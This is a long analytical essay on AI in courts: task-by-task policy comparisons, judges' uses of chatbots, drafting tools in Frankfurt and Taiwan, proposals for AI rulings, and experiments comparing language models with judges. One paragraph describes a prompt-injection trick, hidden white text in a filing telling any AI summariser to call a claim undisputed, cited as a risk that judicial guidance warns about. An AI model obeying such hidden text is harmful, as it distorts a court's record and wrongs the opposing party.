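### Ten tasks and their typical faults

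The table compares the English, Indian and Council of Europe positions on ten common tasks. "Accepted with checks" means a person must verify the output before the court uses it.

| Task | Position | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Accepted, under supervision | The software gives urgent but unusual cases a low priority |
| Transcription | Accepted with checks; Supreme Court of India wants an officer to certify each transcript | A missing "not" reverses a witness's answer |
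| Translation | Accepted with checks | A legal term such as "consideration" comes out in its everyday sense |
| Anonymisation | Accepted; the AI Act treats it as ancillary | The name is gone, but the job and village still identify a witness |
| Summary | Accepted with checks | A true summary omits the decisive fact, or hidden text in a document distorts it |
| Legal research | Accepted with checks by CEPEJ and the Indian draft; the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises against using it to find unfamiliar law | The model invents a ruling, misses one or relies on American law |
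| Drafting | Accepted with checks for routine orders; for judgments, CEPEJ accepts drafts only in standardised cases and Gujarat bars them | The judge corrects the wording and leaves the reasoning alone |
| Recommending an outcome | Non-binding advice only; the Indian draft bars predicting how a dispute will end | The judge looks for reasons to agree |
| Weighing evidence | Barred as a task to delegate; the Indian draft also bars credibility scores | The model prefers a fluent witness to a truthful one |
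| Sentencing | Advisory only in the Indian draft, which bars risk scores; barred in Gujarat; CEPEJ limits AI to technical support where liberty is at stake | Past disparities between groups reappear in new sentences |

Even the accepted tasks depend on checks that take time. The Indian Supreme Court's translation tool, SUVAS, has produced more than 83,000 published translations in 18 languages, ETV Bharat reports. Under the draft regulations, a human would have to verify each new translation against the original. The High Court of Kerala, an Indian state, has made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness testimony, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran. A judge who notices a wrong word while the witness is still in the room can ask the witness about it, but months later she might have only the transcript.

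Courts have moved furthest ahead of CEPEJ's advice in using generative AI for summaries. CEPEJ recommends that courts introduce generative AI in three phases, first for administration, then for routine orders and hearing minutes, and only after good results in both for summarising judgments, appeals and other case documents. But when CEPEJ surveyed its member states in October 2025, 46% of the 33 that replied said their courts already used generative AI, most commonly for summaries and other editorial help. No country mentioned using it to estimate how a case would end.

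Of the countries that used generative AI, 74% mentioned standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52% mentioned tailored ones. CEPEJ prefers tailored tools under public control, partly because a commercial service may send confidential case files abroad or use them to train its models. The English judiciary tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world.

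A party can also tamper with a summary. She could add a line to her written argument in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the file to describe her claim as undisputed. A judge reading the page would not see the line, but a model may follow it. The English judiciary and CEPEJ both warn about this trick, and the High Court of Australia's (2026) AI policy for its justices and staff has a section on it. The danger is greatest when the judge relies on the summary without opening the original, which the English guidance forbids.

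### A tax judge's summaries

*Evans v HMRC* (2025) is an example of how a judge can use AI summaries carefully. Judge Christopher McNall, of the UK's First-tier Tribunal, ruled on an application for disclosure of documents in a tax dispute. In a note at the end of the ruling, he said that he had summarised the papers with Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot available through the judiciary's secure system. He treated the summaries as first drafts and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use the tool for legal research, and he said that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself.

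McNall also explained that the case suited this approach because it raised a procedural question he could decide on paper, without assessing any witness's honesty. Everything that mattered was in the file, so he could compare each summary with its source. A summary of live testimony would be harder to check, because a hesitation or change of tone may not appear in any document.

Nobody outside the tribunal can confirm how thoroughly he checked. But the parties knew their own arguments best, and once he had told them about the summaries, they could look for missing points and raise them on appeal. The English guidance did not require him to tell them. His example suggests that it should, since the disclosure took a few paragraphs and let the parties test the ruling.

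He probably saved more time on writing than on reading. If a judge must read every document, a summary mainly helps her write the part of the ruling that sets out the background and each side's case. This saves a modest amount of time, and a court that wanted to save more would have to let its judges read less.

### A chatbot and the word "landscaping"

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about a question of law itself. In *Snell v United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline in a customer's garden. A child was injured on it and the family sued him. His insurance covered "landscaping", so the court had to consider whether the word included this job. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It gave a broad definition that included paths, fences and water features. He then asked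 whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it could be.

Newsom's first question resembles looking a word up in a dictionary. Language models could plausibly be good evidence of how people use a word, because they learn from so much ordinary writing. Arbel's proposal for checking judges' intuitions relies on a similar idea. In his second question, Newsom asked the model to apply the policy to the facts, which was the issue between the landscaper and his insurer. If Newsom had based his ruling on the answer, the model would have supplied the central step of the judgment.

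The court decided the case on another ground, because the landscaper had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Newsom described his queries in a separate opinion and suggested that models might become one source of evidence among several. He did not want judges to apply a chatbot's answer mechanically.

Unlike a dictionary definition, a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. Newsom returned to this problem a few months later in *United States v Deleon* (2024), where he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The answers differed in length and detail but agreed on the core meaning. That is some evidence of consistency, although models trained on similar text could share the same mistake.

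The parties in *Snell* had no chance to argue about the prompt. A lawyer for the insurer might have suggested asking whether "landscaping" includes installing play equipment, which might have produced a different answer. A judge who wants to use a model this way could send both sides the questions and answers before she rules, as she would with an expert's report.

### Complete drafts in Frankfurt and Taiwan

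The local court in Frankfurt, home to Germany's busiest airport, receives thousands of claims a year from passengers whose flights were late or cancelled. EU law sets the compensation by flight distance, and the airline owes nothing if extraordinary circumstances such as a storm caused the delay. Most rulings therefore repeat the same passages. The court worked with IBM on a program called Frauke, which extracts details such as the flight number and length of delay from the case files. The judge decides who wins, and Frauke helps assemble the ruling from passages that judges wrote for earlier cases.

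In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the country's courts, announced a more ambitious tool for two common types of criminal case, drink-driving and helping fraudsters (typically by letting them use a bank account). A language model trained on past judgments would use the prosecutor's indictment to draft a judgment, which the judge could then edit.

In both courts the judge ends up with a complete ruling to sign. The Frankfurt judge chooses the result before the program assembles the text, using reasons that other judges have already written. The Taiwanese judge could open a draft before forming any view of the case, and the draft's reasons would come from a model given only the prosecution's account.

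Suppose a woman in Taiwan gave her bank details to a man who promised her a job, and he used the account to receive stolen money. Her guilt depends on whether she realised he might be a fraudster. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that she did. If most judgments in the training data are convictions, the model will readily produce a paragraph explaining why any adult would have been suspicious. That paragraph settles the only point in dispute, even though it may look like standard wording.

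Judges were adopting drafts written by others long before AI. In *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), an American trial judge had announced his decision in a short memorandum and then asked the winning side's lawyer to write the detailed findings. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but treated the findings as the judge's own. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), an English judge took about 94% of the words of his judgment from one side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice" but upheld the judgment, because the judge's changes and additions showed that he had considered the other side's case.

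In these rulings, appeal courts accepted that a judge can use a complete draft from someone else and still make the decision. The American court was persuaded because the judge had reached his conclusion before he asked for a draft and had let the losing side respond to the proposed findings. In the English case, the judge had left signs of his own thinking in the text. A judge who receives an AI draft at the start of a case and signs it unchanged has neither reached a conclusion before seeing the draft nor left signs of independent thought in it.

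Law clerks are a harder comparison. Many American judges sign opinions that their clerks wrote, and few people think the clerks decided the cases. Normally the judge has told the clerk which way the case should go, and she can ask afterwards which parts the clerk found difficult. A model can follow the same instruction, and some models can flag points of doubt, though those flags may be unreliable. If a judge gives no instruction and signs whatever the clerk writes, the clerk is in substance deciding the case, and using a model instead is no better.

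The most useful test is whether the judge had decided the outcome and the main reasons before she read the draft. If she had, the draft puts her decision into words and is still assistance, however polished it is. If she learned the outcome and the reasons from the draft, she is reviewing a decision that the model in effect proposed. She can still make it her own by going back to the evidence, but that means doing most of the work the draft was meant to save.

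By this test, Frauke assists judges as long as they actually choose the result first. A small change to the software could alter that. For example, it might start to preselect the passage rejecting the airline's defence because judges had chosen that passage in nine out of ten earlier cases. It would then be recommending that outcome in every case, including those where a storm really had closed the airport. Under the AI Act, extracting a flight number could count as a narrow procedural task, but it would be hard to argue that preselecting the result does not materially influence the outcome.

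The test has a weakness, because judges sometimes settle their views only as they write. As Pasquale and Malgieri pointed out, writing out the reasons can expose a flaw in them, and an AI draft removes that check even if the judge chose the outcome first. The loss is small in a passenger claim, where judges have worked through the same reasoning many times, but much larger in a case that depends on what one woman knew about one man.

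CEPEJ similarly would let generative AI propose drafts only in highly standardised procedures with well-established precedents. It suggests pilots in areas such as small claims, fixed fines and undisputed wage claims where all the evidence is in documents. Many passenger claims would fit that description, but drink-driving and fraud cases would not, because they can end in prison and CEPEJ limits AI to technical support where someone's liberty is at stake. A judge in Gujarat could not use a model to draft a ruling in any of these cases.

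Courts that allow complete drafts could make judges enter a provisional outcome and a sentence of reasons before the software shows them anything. They could also have the model write a draft for each side, so that either result is equally easy to sign. CEPEJ wants all parties to have equal access to AI outputs, which might mean showing them the draft as well, as the American judge did with the proposed findings. The Indian draft regulations would make that difficult, since they forbid any use of AI that compromises the confidentiality of a judge's deliberations. All these safeguards also take time, which is scarcest in the courts with the longest backlogs, where AI drafts would help most.

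## The case for letting AI decide routine disputes

A judge who properly checks every AI draft saves only a modest amount of time. Some lawyers and judges have therefore asked whether AI should decide small disputes itself, with a human judge stepping in only if a party refuses AI or appeals.

### Claims that nobody decides

One argument for letting AI decide routine disputes is that many people with a dispute never get a ruling. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a speech in Edinburgh, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, estimated that some 15 million people there have a civil dispute each year, counting arguments with utility companies and over eBay purchases. The county courts, which handle most civil claims, receive fewer than two million a year, and most of their judgments go to claimants whose opponents never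 replied. Many of the other disputes end with a refund or an apology, so the gap does not measure injustice, but some people with good claims give up.

In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, says his 2016 review of the civil courts found that their main weakness was poor access for people with small or moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much for the sums involved, and a claimant who lost might have to pay the other side's costs as well. Claims also take most of a year to reach a hearing, according to Prince in *How digital reform could rescue the county courts*.

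Suppose a customer refuses to pay a decorator £900, and she writes the money off because she cannot face a year of paperwork. She loses as much as if a judge had wrongly ruled against her. Error rates for court rulings don't include her loss, because no court ruled on her case.

Briggs expects a "tsunami" of claims from people without lawyers, because a free chatbot can draft a claim in seconds while court staff and judges need far longer to read it. In November 2026 his colleague Lord Sales said the surge had already begun, according to the Bulgarian article *AI искове, AI съдия* ("AI claims, AI judge"). Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fund many more civil judges, because the criminal courts have a worse backlog. He also rules out raising court fees to deter claims, citing *UNISON* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down fees for employment tribunals.

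Briggs thinks AI assistance would not close this gap, because a human would still have to read and decide every case. This is the best reason to go beyond the rule that AI may assist but not decide. If he is right and nobody pays for more judges, courts that keep the rule will have either longer queues or judges who approve drafts they have barely read.

### Judging by results

Eugene Volokh, the law professor with whom Pasquale and Malgieri disagree, made a theoretical case for this position in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that we should judge a decision-maker by the quality of its output, not by how it produces it. If a program diagnosed illness reliably, he reasons, doctors should use it whether or not anyone called it intelligent, and he thinks the same is true of a program that writes good judicial opinions.

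Volokh proposes testing whether a program is good enough by having it do the same work as a group of ordinary human performers. A panel of experts would compare the results without knowing which came from the program, judging judicial opinions by how persuasive they are. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human.

Persuasiveness is a reasonable measure where lawyers cannot agree on the right answer, but it is risky to use with language models because they can make a wrong answer sound as convincing as a right one. Panel members would also need the case files, because they could not tell from the opinions alone that a model had left out a fact.

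Volokh also sets a more realistic standard by comparing a model with an average judge, rather than the ideal judge critics often use. The decorator's alternative is no judge at all, so even a model that made somewhat more mistakes than a judge might leave her better off. But if her customer refused to pay because the work was bad, he is safe as long as she can't afford to sue, and a cheap but mistaken ruling would harm him. Deciding more disputes is therefore an improvement only if the rulings correct more wrongs than they create.

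Human judges also disagree with one another. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another in the same building. Asylum rulings often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant, so rulings on unpaid invoices probably vary less. Still, a court could use one fixed version of a model for every claim, with settings that make it give the same answer to the same file.

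That consistency would make the model's mistakes more dangerous. When one judge misreads a clause in a phone company's standard contract, the customers in her courtroom lose, but other judges may still read it correctly. Every customer who relies on the clause would lose if the model misread it. The mistake would at least be easier to find and correct, if someone looked for it.

### What three senior judges have proposed

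Vos thinks economics will make AI rulings in routine cases inevitable. In Edinburgh he predicted that specialised programs would decide many such cases as reliably as human judges. At first the parties would have to agree to this, but he expects people to accept the rulings automatically once they see how much faster and cheaper the programs are. His main example is compensation for personal injury. Once the parties know who was at fault, the judge sets the amount largely by comparing the injury with recent awards. He noted that a French group, Le Club des Juristes, had also recommended considering algorithms for such cases.

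He developed the argument in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), given in Sydney in August. He said people already accept automated rulings, pointing to eBay, which by his account decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. This shows that people will use a fast automated service for disputes over small purchases. It is weaker evidence about courts, because eBay's users can generally still sue, and some of the 60 million disputes may have ended when the seller agreed to a refund.

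Vos would allow AI to make a judicial decision only with the fully informed consent of the parties, and he thinks Parliament would have to change the law first. He argued in Edinburgh that a government might use AI to work out someone's pension, but that a court is that person's last chance to challenge the result. He conceded in Sydney that most countries have neither built the necessary models nor tested them for reliability and bias, so his claim that they will match human judges is a forecast.

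Briggs leaves it to the public to decide whether AI should replace judges, and for which cases. He calls this a "democratic question" because taxpayers would have to pay for human judges. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human judge if their liberty, home, access to their children or financial survival were at risk. He expects the dividing line to move over time.

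He based this guess on discussions during his review ten years earlier, long before ChatGPT was released. Taxpayers may also judge the question differently from litigants, because someone who never expects to sue has more reason to want cheap courts than to worry about their mistakes.

In a speech in November 2026, which Hilborne reported in *Sales* (2026), Sales suggested two ways of letting AI decide disputes. The parties could agree to let AI decide a particular class of dispute, or AI could make the first decision in a specialist field such as planning or welfare, with a human court able to review it. He pointed out that human rights law already leaves room for both. He named low-value civil disputes as another field for experiment, treated serious crime separately, and warned that judges could lose the skill to check AI.

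The three judges disagree about who must agree to AI rulings. Vos requires the agreement of the parties, and Briggs requires that of the public. Sales's second route appears to need no consent from the person concerned, as long as a court can review the decision.

None of this is official policy in England and Wales. In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI and Vos's successor, issued a position statement that bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). Lord Reed, the president of the Supreme Court, has warned that AI-made decisions could undermine public trust (Legal Cheek, *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice*, 2026). Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the same court, thinks AI should never replace human judges (Scottish Legal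 News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to be bound by the ruling of someone outside the court system, has gone further than the courts. The American Arbitration Association and its international division now offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone and fall below a value limit. Vos was unsure whether the limit was $25,000 or $50,000.

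Suppose a builder claims $18,000 for extra work, and the client says the original price covered it. Both must agree to use the system before they submit their arguments, along with the contract, invoices and emails. The association says the system summarises each side's case and lets the parties correct the summary. This step could catch an important omission, because the builder is likely to know which email matters.

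The AI arbitrator then evaluates the claims and drafts an award with reasons. The association says its developers trained the AI on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. A human arbitrator reviews the draft's reasoning and result before the award becomes final.

Despite its name, the AI arbitrator formally only assists, because a human makes the final decision. But the human reads the AI's draft before forming his own view, and Vos doubts that such reviews will stay thorough. He expects that a judge who receives 1,000 machine decisions will end up approving them under pressure of time and money.

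In August 2026 Vos was still waiting to see how popular the service would be. Its popularity would show whether businesses like a fast, cheap award, but not whether the human review works. Vos also thinks the losing side might ask a court, on public policy grounds, not to enforce an AI-made award, which could make the service less attractive.

### Estonia's payment orders

In 2022 the Estonian justice ministry denied that it had ever had a project to create a "robot judge" and said it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps in the courts. *Wired* had reported in 2019 that the ministry wanted such a judge for claims under €7,000, and many articles on AI judges say that Estonia has one.

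Estonia's fast track for payment orders is the procedure best suited to AI decisions. A creditor states the debt on an online form, and the court sends the debtor a demand. If the debtor objects, the fast track ends and the creditor must bring an ordinary case before a judge. If the debtor neither pays nor objects in time, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce.

A fixed-rule program could handle nearly all of this. It could check the form, calculate the fee, send the demand and count the days. It would not have to weigh evidence or interpret a contract, because nobody in the fast track examines whether the debt is real. Estonia's experience is therefore evidence that courts can automate the handling of undisputed debts, but it is almost no evidence of whether AI can decide a dispute.

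The fast track also relies on people to defend themselves. A woman who owes nothing but never opens the demand will receive the same order as a real debtor. An AI court that relied on appeals to correct its mistakes would have the same weakness.

### What a right of appeal can repair

The effect of appeals depends heavily on who brings them. Suppose a court receives 1,000 small claims. Human judges would get 100 of them (10%) wrong. An AI system would get 120 (12%) wrong, but the losers can ask a human judge to rehear the case. They do so in 200 cases, and the judges get 10% of those wrong too.

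| | Half of the wrong rulings appealed | A tenth of the wrong rulings appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings that nobody appeals | 60 | 108 |
| Wrong rulings that the judges fail to correct | 6 | about 1 |
| Right rulings that the judges overturn by mistake | 14 | about 19 |
| Wrong outcomes at the end | 80 | 128 |

The number of appeals is the same in both columns. If w is the number of wrong rulings among the 200 appeals, the number of wrong outcomes at the end is

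(120 − w) + 10% × 200 = 140 − w.

For the AI court to do better than judges who heard all 1,000 claims without any appeals, w must be more than 40, which means over a third of the people the AI wrongly ruled against would have to appeal. If fewer than 20 of them did, the appeals would create more errors than they removed, as in the second column, where the total rises from 120 to 128.

In the second column, people with correct rulings appeal about twice as often as people with wrong ones (188 of 880, or 21%, against 10%). This is plausible because a debt-collection company has staff who can routinely appeal every loss, while a debtor who works nights may not understand that the ruling against her is wrong.

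The example also makes favourable assumptions about appeals. Its judges start afresh, whereas English appeal courts normally review the first ruling rather than rehearing the case. A misleading document that caused the model's error may also mislead the judge. A fairer comparison would give the human court a right of appeal too. If half of its 100 wrong rulings were among 200 appeals, only 70 wrong outcomes would remain, fewer than in either column for the AI court.

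On the other hand, the AI court uses only 200 human hearings, while the human court without appeals uses 1,000. If the court kept its judges, it could use the other 800 hearings for people like the decorator who would otherwise never get a ruling. If the government cut the number of judges to match, the AI court would save public money but wouldn't hear any more people.

A court could also have judges look for mistakes in AI rulings instead of relying on the losing parties to find them. Judges could review a random sample to measure the error rate, but this would correct few errors, because 200 randomly chosen rulings would include only about 24 wrong ones. They would probably find more errors by reviewing rulings against people who had no lawyer or had not taken part in the case.

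### Consent, value limits and written evidence

It is hard to object to a process that both sides freely chose, but a court that required consent would leave out many of the unresolved claims that made AI rulings attractive. The decorator would like a ruling tomorrow, while a customer who can't pay gains from every month of delay and has little reason to agree. Consent is more likely where both sides want to finish, as when an insurer has admitted fault and only the amount of compensation is in dispute.

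People may also agree to an AI ruling because a human hearing is too expensive or too slow. If an AI ruling is free and takes a day, while a human hearing costs £100 and takes a year, a claimant who needs the money for rent has little choice. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that a speed skater had not freely given up her right to go to court, because she would have had to leave her profession if she refused arbitration. A claimant who had to choose between AI and abandoning her claim could make a similar argument. Her consent would be freer if the human hearing cost the same as the AI ruling and took place within a few months.

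Companies might also write consent to AI rulings into their standard terms. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in consumer contracts, even though few customers read them. British law does not bind consumers to such clauses for claims of £5,000 or less, and Parliament could extend that rule to AI rulings in court. A sensible rule would accept consent only after the dispute has begun, when the parties know what they might lose.

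Vos wants consent to be fully informed, which would be hard to achieve in small claims. A report that Prince helped to write for the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, found that most people who want to bring a small claim are puzzled by how justice works. They would need more than a box marked "I agree to a decision by AI". They would need to know at least how often the system is wrong in cases like theirs and how to get a human judge if they lose.

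Value limits protect people from large losses, but they don't account for how much a smaller sum matters to the person who loses it. Wrongly losing £400 may only annoy a landlord, but it may leave his former tenant unable to pay the deposit on her next flat. In England, a judgment debt also stays on a public register for six years unless the debtor pays within a month, and being on the register can make it harder to borrow or rent.

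Housing is a good test of value limits. Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports that Vos told housing lawyers AI is ideally suited to sorting out payment data in rent disputes. Adding up missed payments is routine work, and the total may be only £900. But if the landlord wants to use those arrears to evict the tenant, she could lose her home, and by Briggs's standard the case should go to a human. His standard, based on what the person could lose, is better than a value limit but harder to apply, because the court would have to find out about each person's circumstances before deciding who should hear the case.

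A small claim can raise a new legal question. If a bank charges a million customers a £12 fee that may be unlawful, each dispute is tiny, but a ruling on one could affect all the others. The first case should go to a judge, and AI could perhaps apply her ruling to the rest.

Restricting AI to cases decided on documents means it never has to judge a witness. This restriction works well for a late flight, where the records show almost everything that matters. But if a decorator says the customer agreed by phone to pay for a second coat of paint, there may be no document to prove it. A judge could question them both and notice if either changed their story. A model given only their written statements would have to guess, or rule against whoever has to prove the point.

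Written procedures also favour people who write well and keep records, though chatbots have made writing well less of an advantage. Lady Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, told peers that many judges find submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to digest when AI has helped to draft them, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). But a chatbot can't supply a missing receipt, so a company with complete records would still have an advantage over a customer without them.

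### Human judges for the rich

The usual objection to AI courts is that they would create two tiers of justice, with human judges who listen for people with large claims and machines for people with small ones. Since poor people mostly have small claims, the machines would mostly judge the poor. Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, warns that careless use of AI could produce a "bargain basement justice system", according to Saxton Bampfylde's *Why AI must be our partner not our replacement*.

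Supporters can answer that civil justice already has tiers. A company with a £5 million claim gets experienced lawyers and a trial lasting days or weeks, while the decorator waits most of a year for a short hearing, if she sues at all. An AI ruling might narrow that gap. It would also not have to be worse because it was cheaper. If AI turned out to be more accurate than judges in routine cases, people with small claims would get better rulings than people with large ones.

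This answer works as long as people with small claims can still reach a judge. Once most of them use AI, a government looking for savings may let human hearings become slower and more expensive until few people choose them. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, warned of a related danger in a lecture reported by Rozenberg in *Intelligence v Independence*. If courts buy and assess AI mainly for its efficiency, she said, managers' targets may override the judiciary's constitutional role.

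The choices of wealthy litigants would be some evidence of the quality of AI rulings. Vos sees no reason in principle to stop competent businesses from using an AI arbitrator, and the construction service will show whether they want to. The objection that AI provides a court for the poor would be hard to sustain if large companies used it for their own disputes with one another, but much stronger if they insisted on human judges for themselves and required AI rulings in their customers' contracts.

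Governments could protect people with small claims by guaranteeing a human hearing, for the same fee and within a fixed time, to anyone who asked for one. They would then have to keep judges available for an unpredictable number of cases, so they could not budget for the full savings. If half of all claimants still wanted a judge, most of the backlog that led Briggs to consider AI rulings might remain.

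## How AI rulings compare with human ones in experiments

Several research groups have begun to test Vos's forecast that AI will decide routine cases as reliably as judges. Since early 2025 they have given language models cases that judges, law students or members of the public had already decided, and compared the answers.

### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment with 31 US federal judges. Each judge read a file based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and decided whether to uphold the lower court's conviction. Copies of the file differed in whether the defendant looked sympathetic and whether the precedent supported the lower court. The judges upheld the conviction about 45 percentage points more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, while the precedent had no detectable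 effect. Their written reasons did not mention the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, but sympathy did not. Law students in the human experiment had shown the same pattern.

Posner and Saran, of the University of Chicago, then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary they had the model Claude write and then lightly edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

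This design shows what influences a decision, because the researchers know exactly how the copies differ, but it does not show which decision was right. The results are also imprecise, because only about eight judges read each version. If one judge had changed her mind, the result for that version would have moved by about 13 percentage points. The file also supplied the facts, whereas a trial judge would first have had to decide which witnesses to believe. Almost none of the experiments that follow test that.

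### Which state's law applies to a car crash

For their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran chose the more ordinary question of which state's law applies to a car accident. Suppose two friends from Kansas crash in Nebraska, and the passenger sues the driver. A Wyoming court follows a rule that leaves the judge little to weigh, applying the law of the place where the accident happened, which is Nebraska. A South Dakota court follows a standard that calls for judgment, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

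Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already put this kind of problem to 61 federal judges. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions. They assumed that under the South Dakota standard a judge should choose the state where both parties live. By that measure, the judges followed the law 52% of the time and GPT-5 did every time. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* ("GPT-5 outperforms federal judges in a legal reasoning experiment") reports that sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either group. In two of the Wyoming versions, every judge also followed the law.

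Posner and Saran also tested other models, and Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* ("AI as a judge") gives their scores.

| Decision-maker | Released | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 92% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| Federal judges | | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |
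| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months later, scored 100%. The top four models all write out their working before they answer, which may explain part of the difference. Anyone who tested only GPT-4.1 could have concluded that language models can't handle this question, but GPT-5's score shows that at least one can.

A model could score 50% by guessing or by making a consistent error about one state's law. For example, a model that always chose the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota version.

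The judges' 52% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge that their design mixes up the form of the law with its content, because the rule always pointed to the place of the accident and the standard to the parties' home. If judges did worse in South Dakota, it may be because they found the standard loose or because they preferred the law of the place of the accident. In court they would also have had a clerk to research the question.

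### Strict rule-following as a possible defect

Posner does not conclude that models make better judges. In an April 2026 lecture reported by UChicago News, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experience makes people better at judging, and experienced judges depart from the rules more often than students do, then they may have learned some of those departures from experience. On this view, judges learn to recognise cases in which a rule produces an injustice its drafters did not foresee.

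Suppose a tenant has 14 days to contest an eviction and files on day 15 because she was in hospital. A strict reading of the deadline would end her case, but an experienced judge might look for a way to hear it, perhaps by counting the 14 days from when she could first have read the notice.

Posner suspects that models can't easily learn this from legal texts, which contain what he calls the "official story". Judges write opinions as though the law alone produced the result and leave out whatever else influenced them. A model trained on those opinions learns how judges justify decisions but may learn much less about how they make them.

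The two experiments give this argument uneven support. In the war-crimes appeal, sympathy clearly influenced the judges, but they did not say so in their reasons. A defendant who lost because he came across badly could not appeal on that ground, because nobody had stated it. An unstated preference for likeable people also helps only likeable people, whereas the judge in the tenant's case could openly cite the tenant's stay in hospital.

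In the car-crash experiment, the judges did not favour the sympathetic party, so sympathy does not explain why they departed from the law almost half the time. They may have thought the other state's law was fairer in general. Some departures were mistakes, since Posner said in his lecture that the judges occasionally made factual and legal errors. The departures are weak evidence of wisdom, and on such a technical question most litigants would presumably prefer the answer the law gives.

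Posner and Saran doubt that there are many cases where we want the rules applied strictly. Flight-delay claims like those in Frankfurt seem to be a good example of such cases, because EU law fixes the amount of compensation and passengers benefit from getting the same answer in every court.

A larger study suggests that the rigidity depends partly on the model's instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide by what was just. People given the same written cases balanced law and justice.

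Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less rigid by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, but the models stayed far more rigid than people. Prompting had no effect in Posner and Saran's experiments. All three models are from 2024 or 2025, and neither result shows whether a developer could train a model to strike the balance. Deciding what balance to train for may be harder, since judges disagree about it.

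### How much judges differ from one another

To measure how much human judges vary, researchers need many of them to decide the same case, but judges are reluctant to do this. *The Judge Variable* (2025) remarks that they tend to take offence at suggestions that their rulings are inconsistent. Its experiment instead trains a separate model on each judge's past rulings and compares these models with a general model trained on the rulings of many judges.

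The classic direct test of how much judges' sentences vary is *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), in which 50 American federal judges proposed sentences from the same 20 case files. For one extortionist, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Findings like this helped persuade Congress to introduce sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, so sentences in American federal courts probably vary less today.

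*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences given by 123 retired judges with those given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude under several styles of prompt. Both groups sentenced the same two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did.

Less variation means fewer mistakes only if the typical sentence is about right. Let s be the right sentence, m the average sentence that a decision-maker gives for such a case, and σ the standard deviation around that average. Then

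average squared error = (m − s)² + σ².

Suppose the right sentence is four years. Human judges average four years with a standard deviation of 1.5, so their average squared error is 0 + 2.25 = 2.25. A model that always gives five years has a squared error of 1, which is better than the judges', but one that always gives six has a squared error of 4, which is worse. The second model treats all defendants alike, but it sentences each of them to two years too many.

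In practice nobody knows the correct sentence, so the study of retired judges used their average sentence as a conservative benchmark. This is sensible when there is nothing better, but agreement with it only measures how well a model imitates judges. If judges as a group punish some kind of offender too harshly, a model that copies them will still score as accurate.

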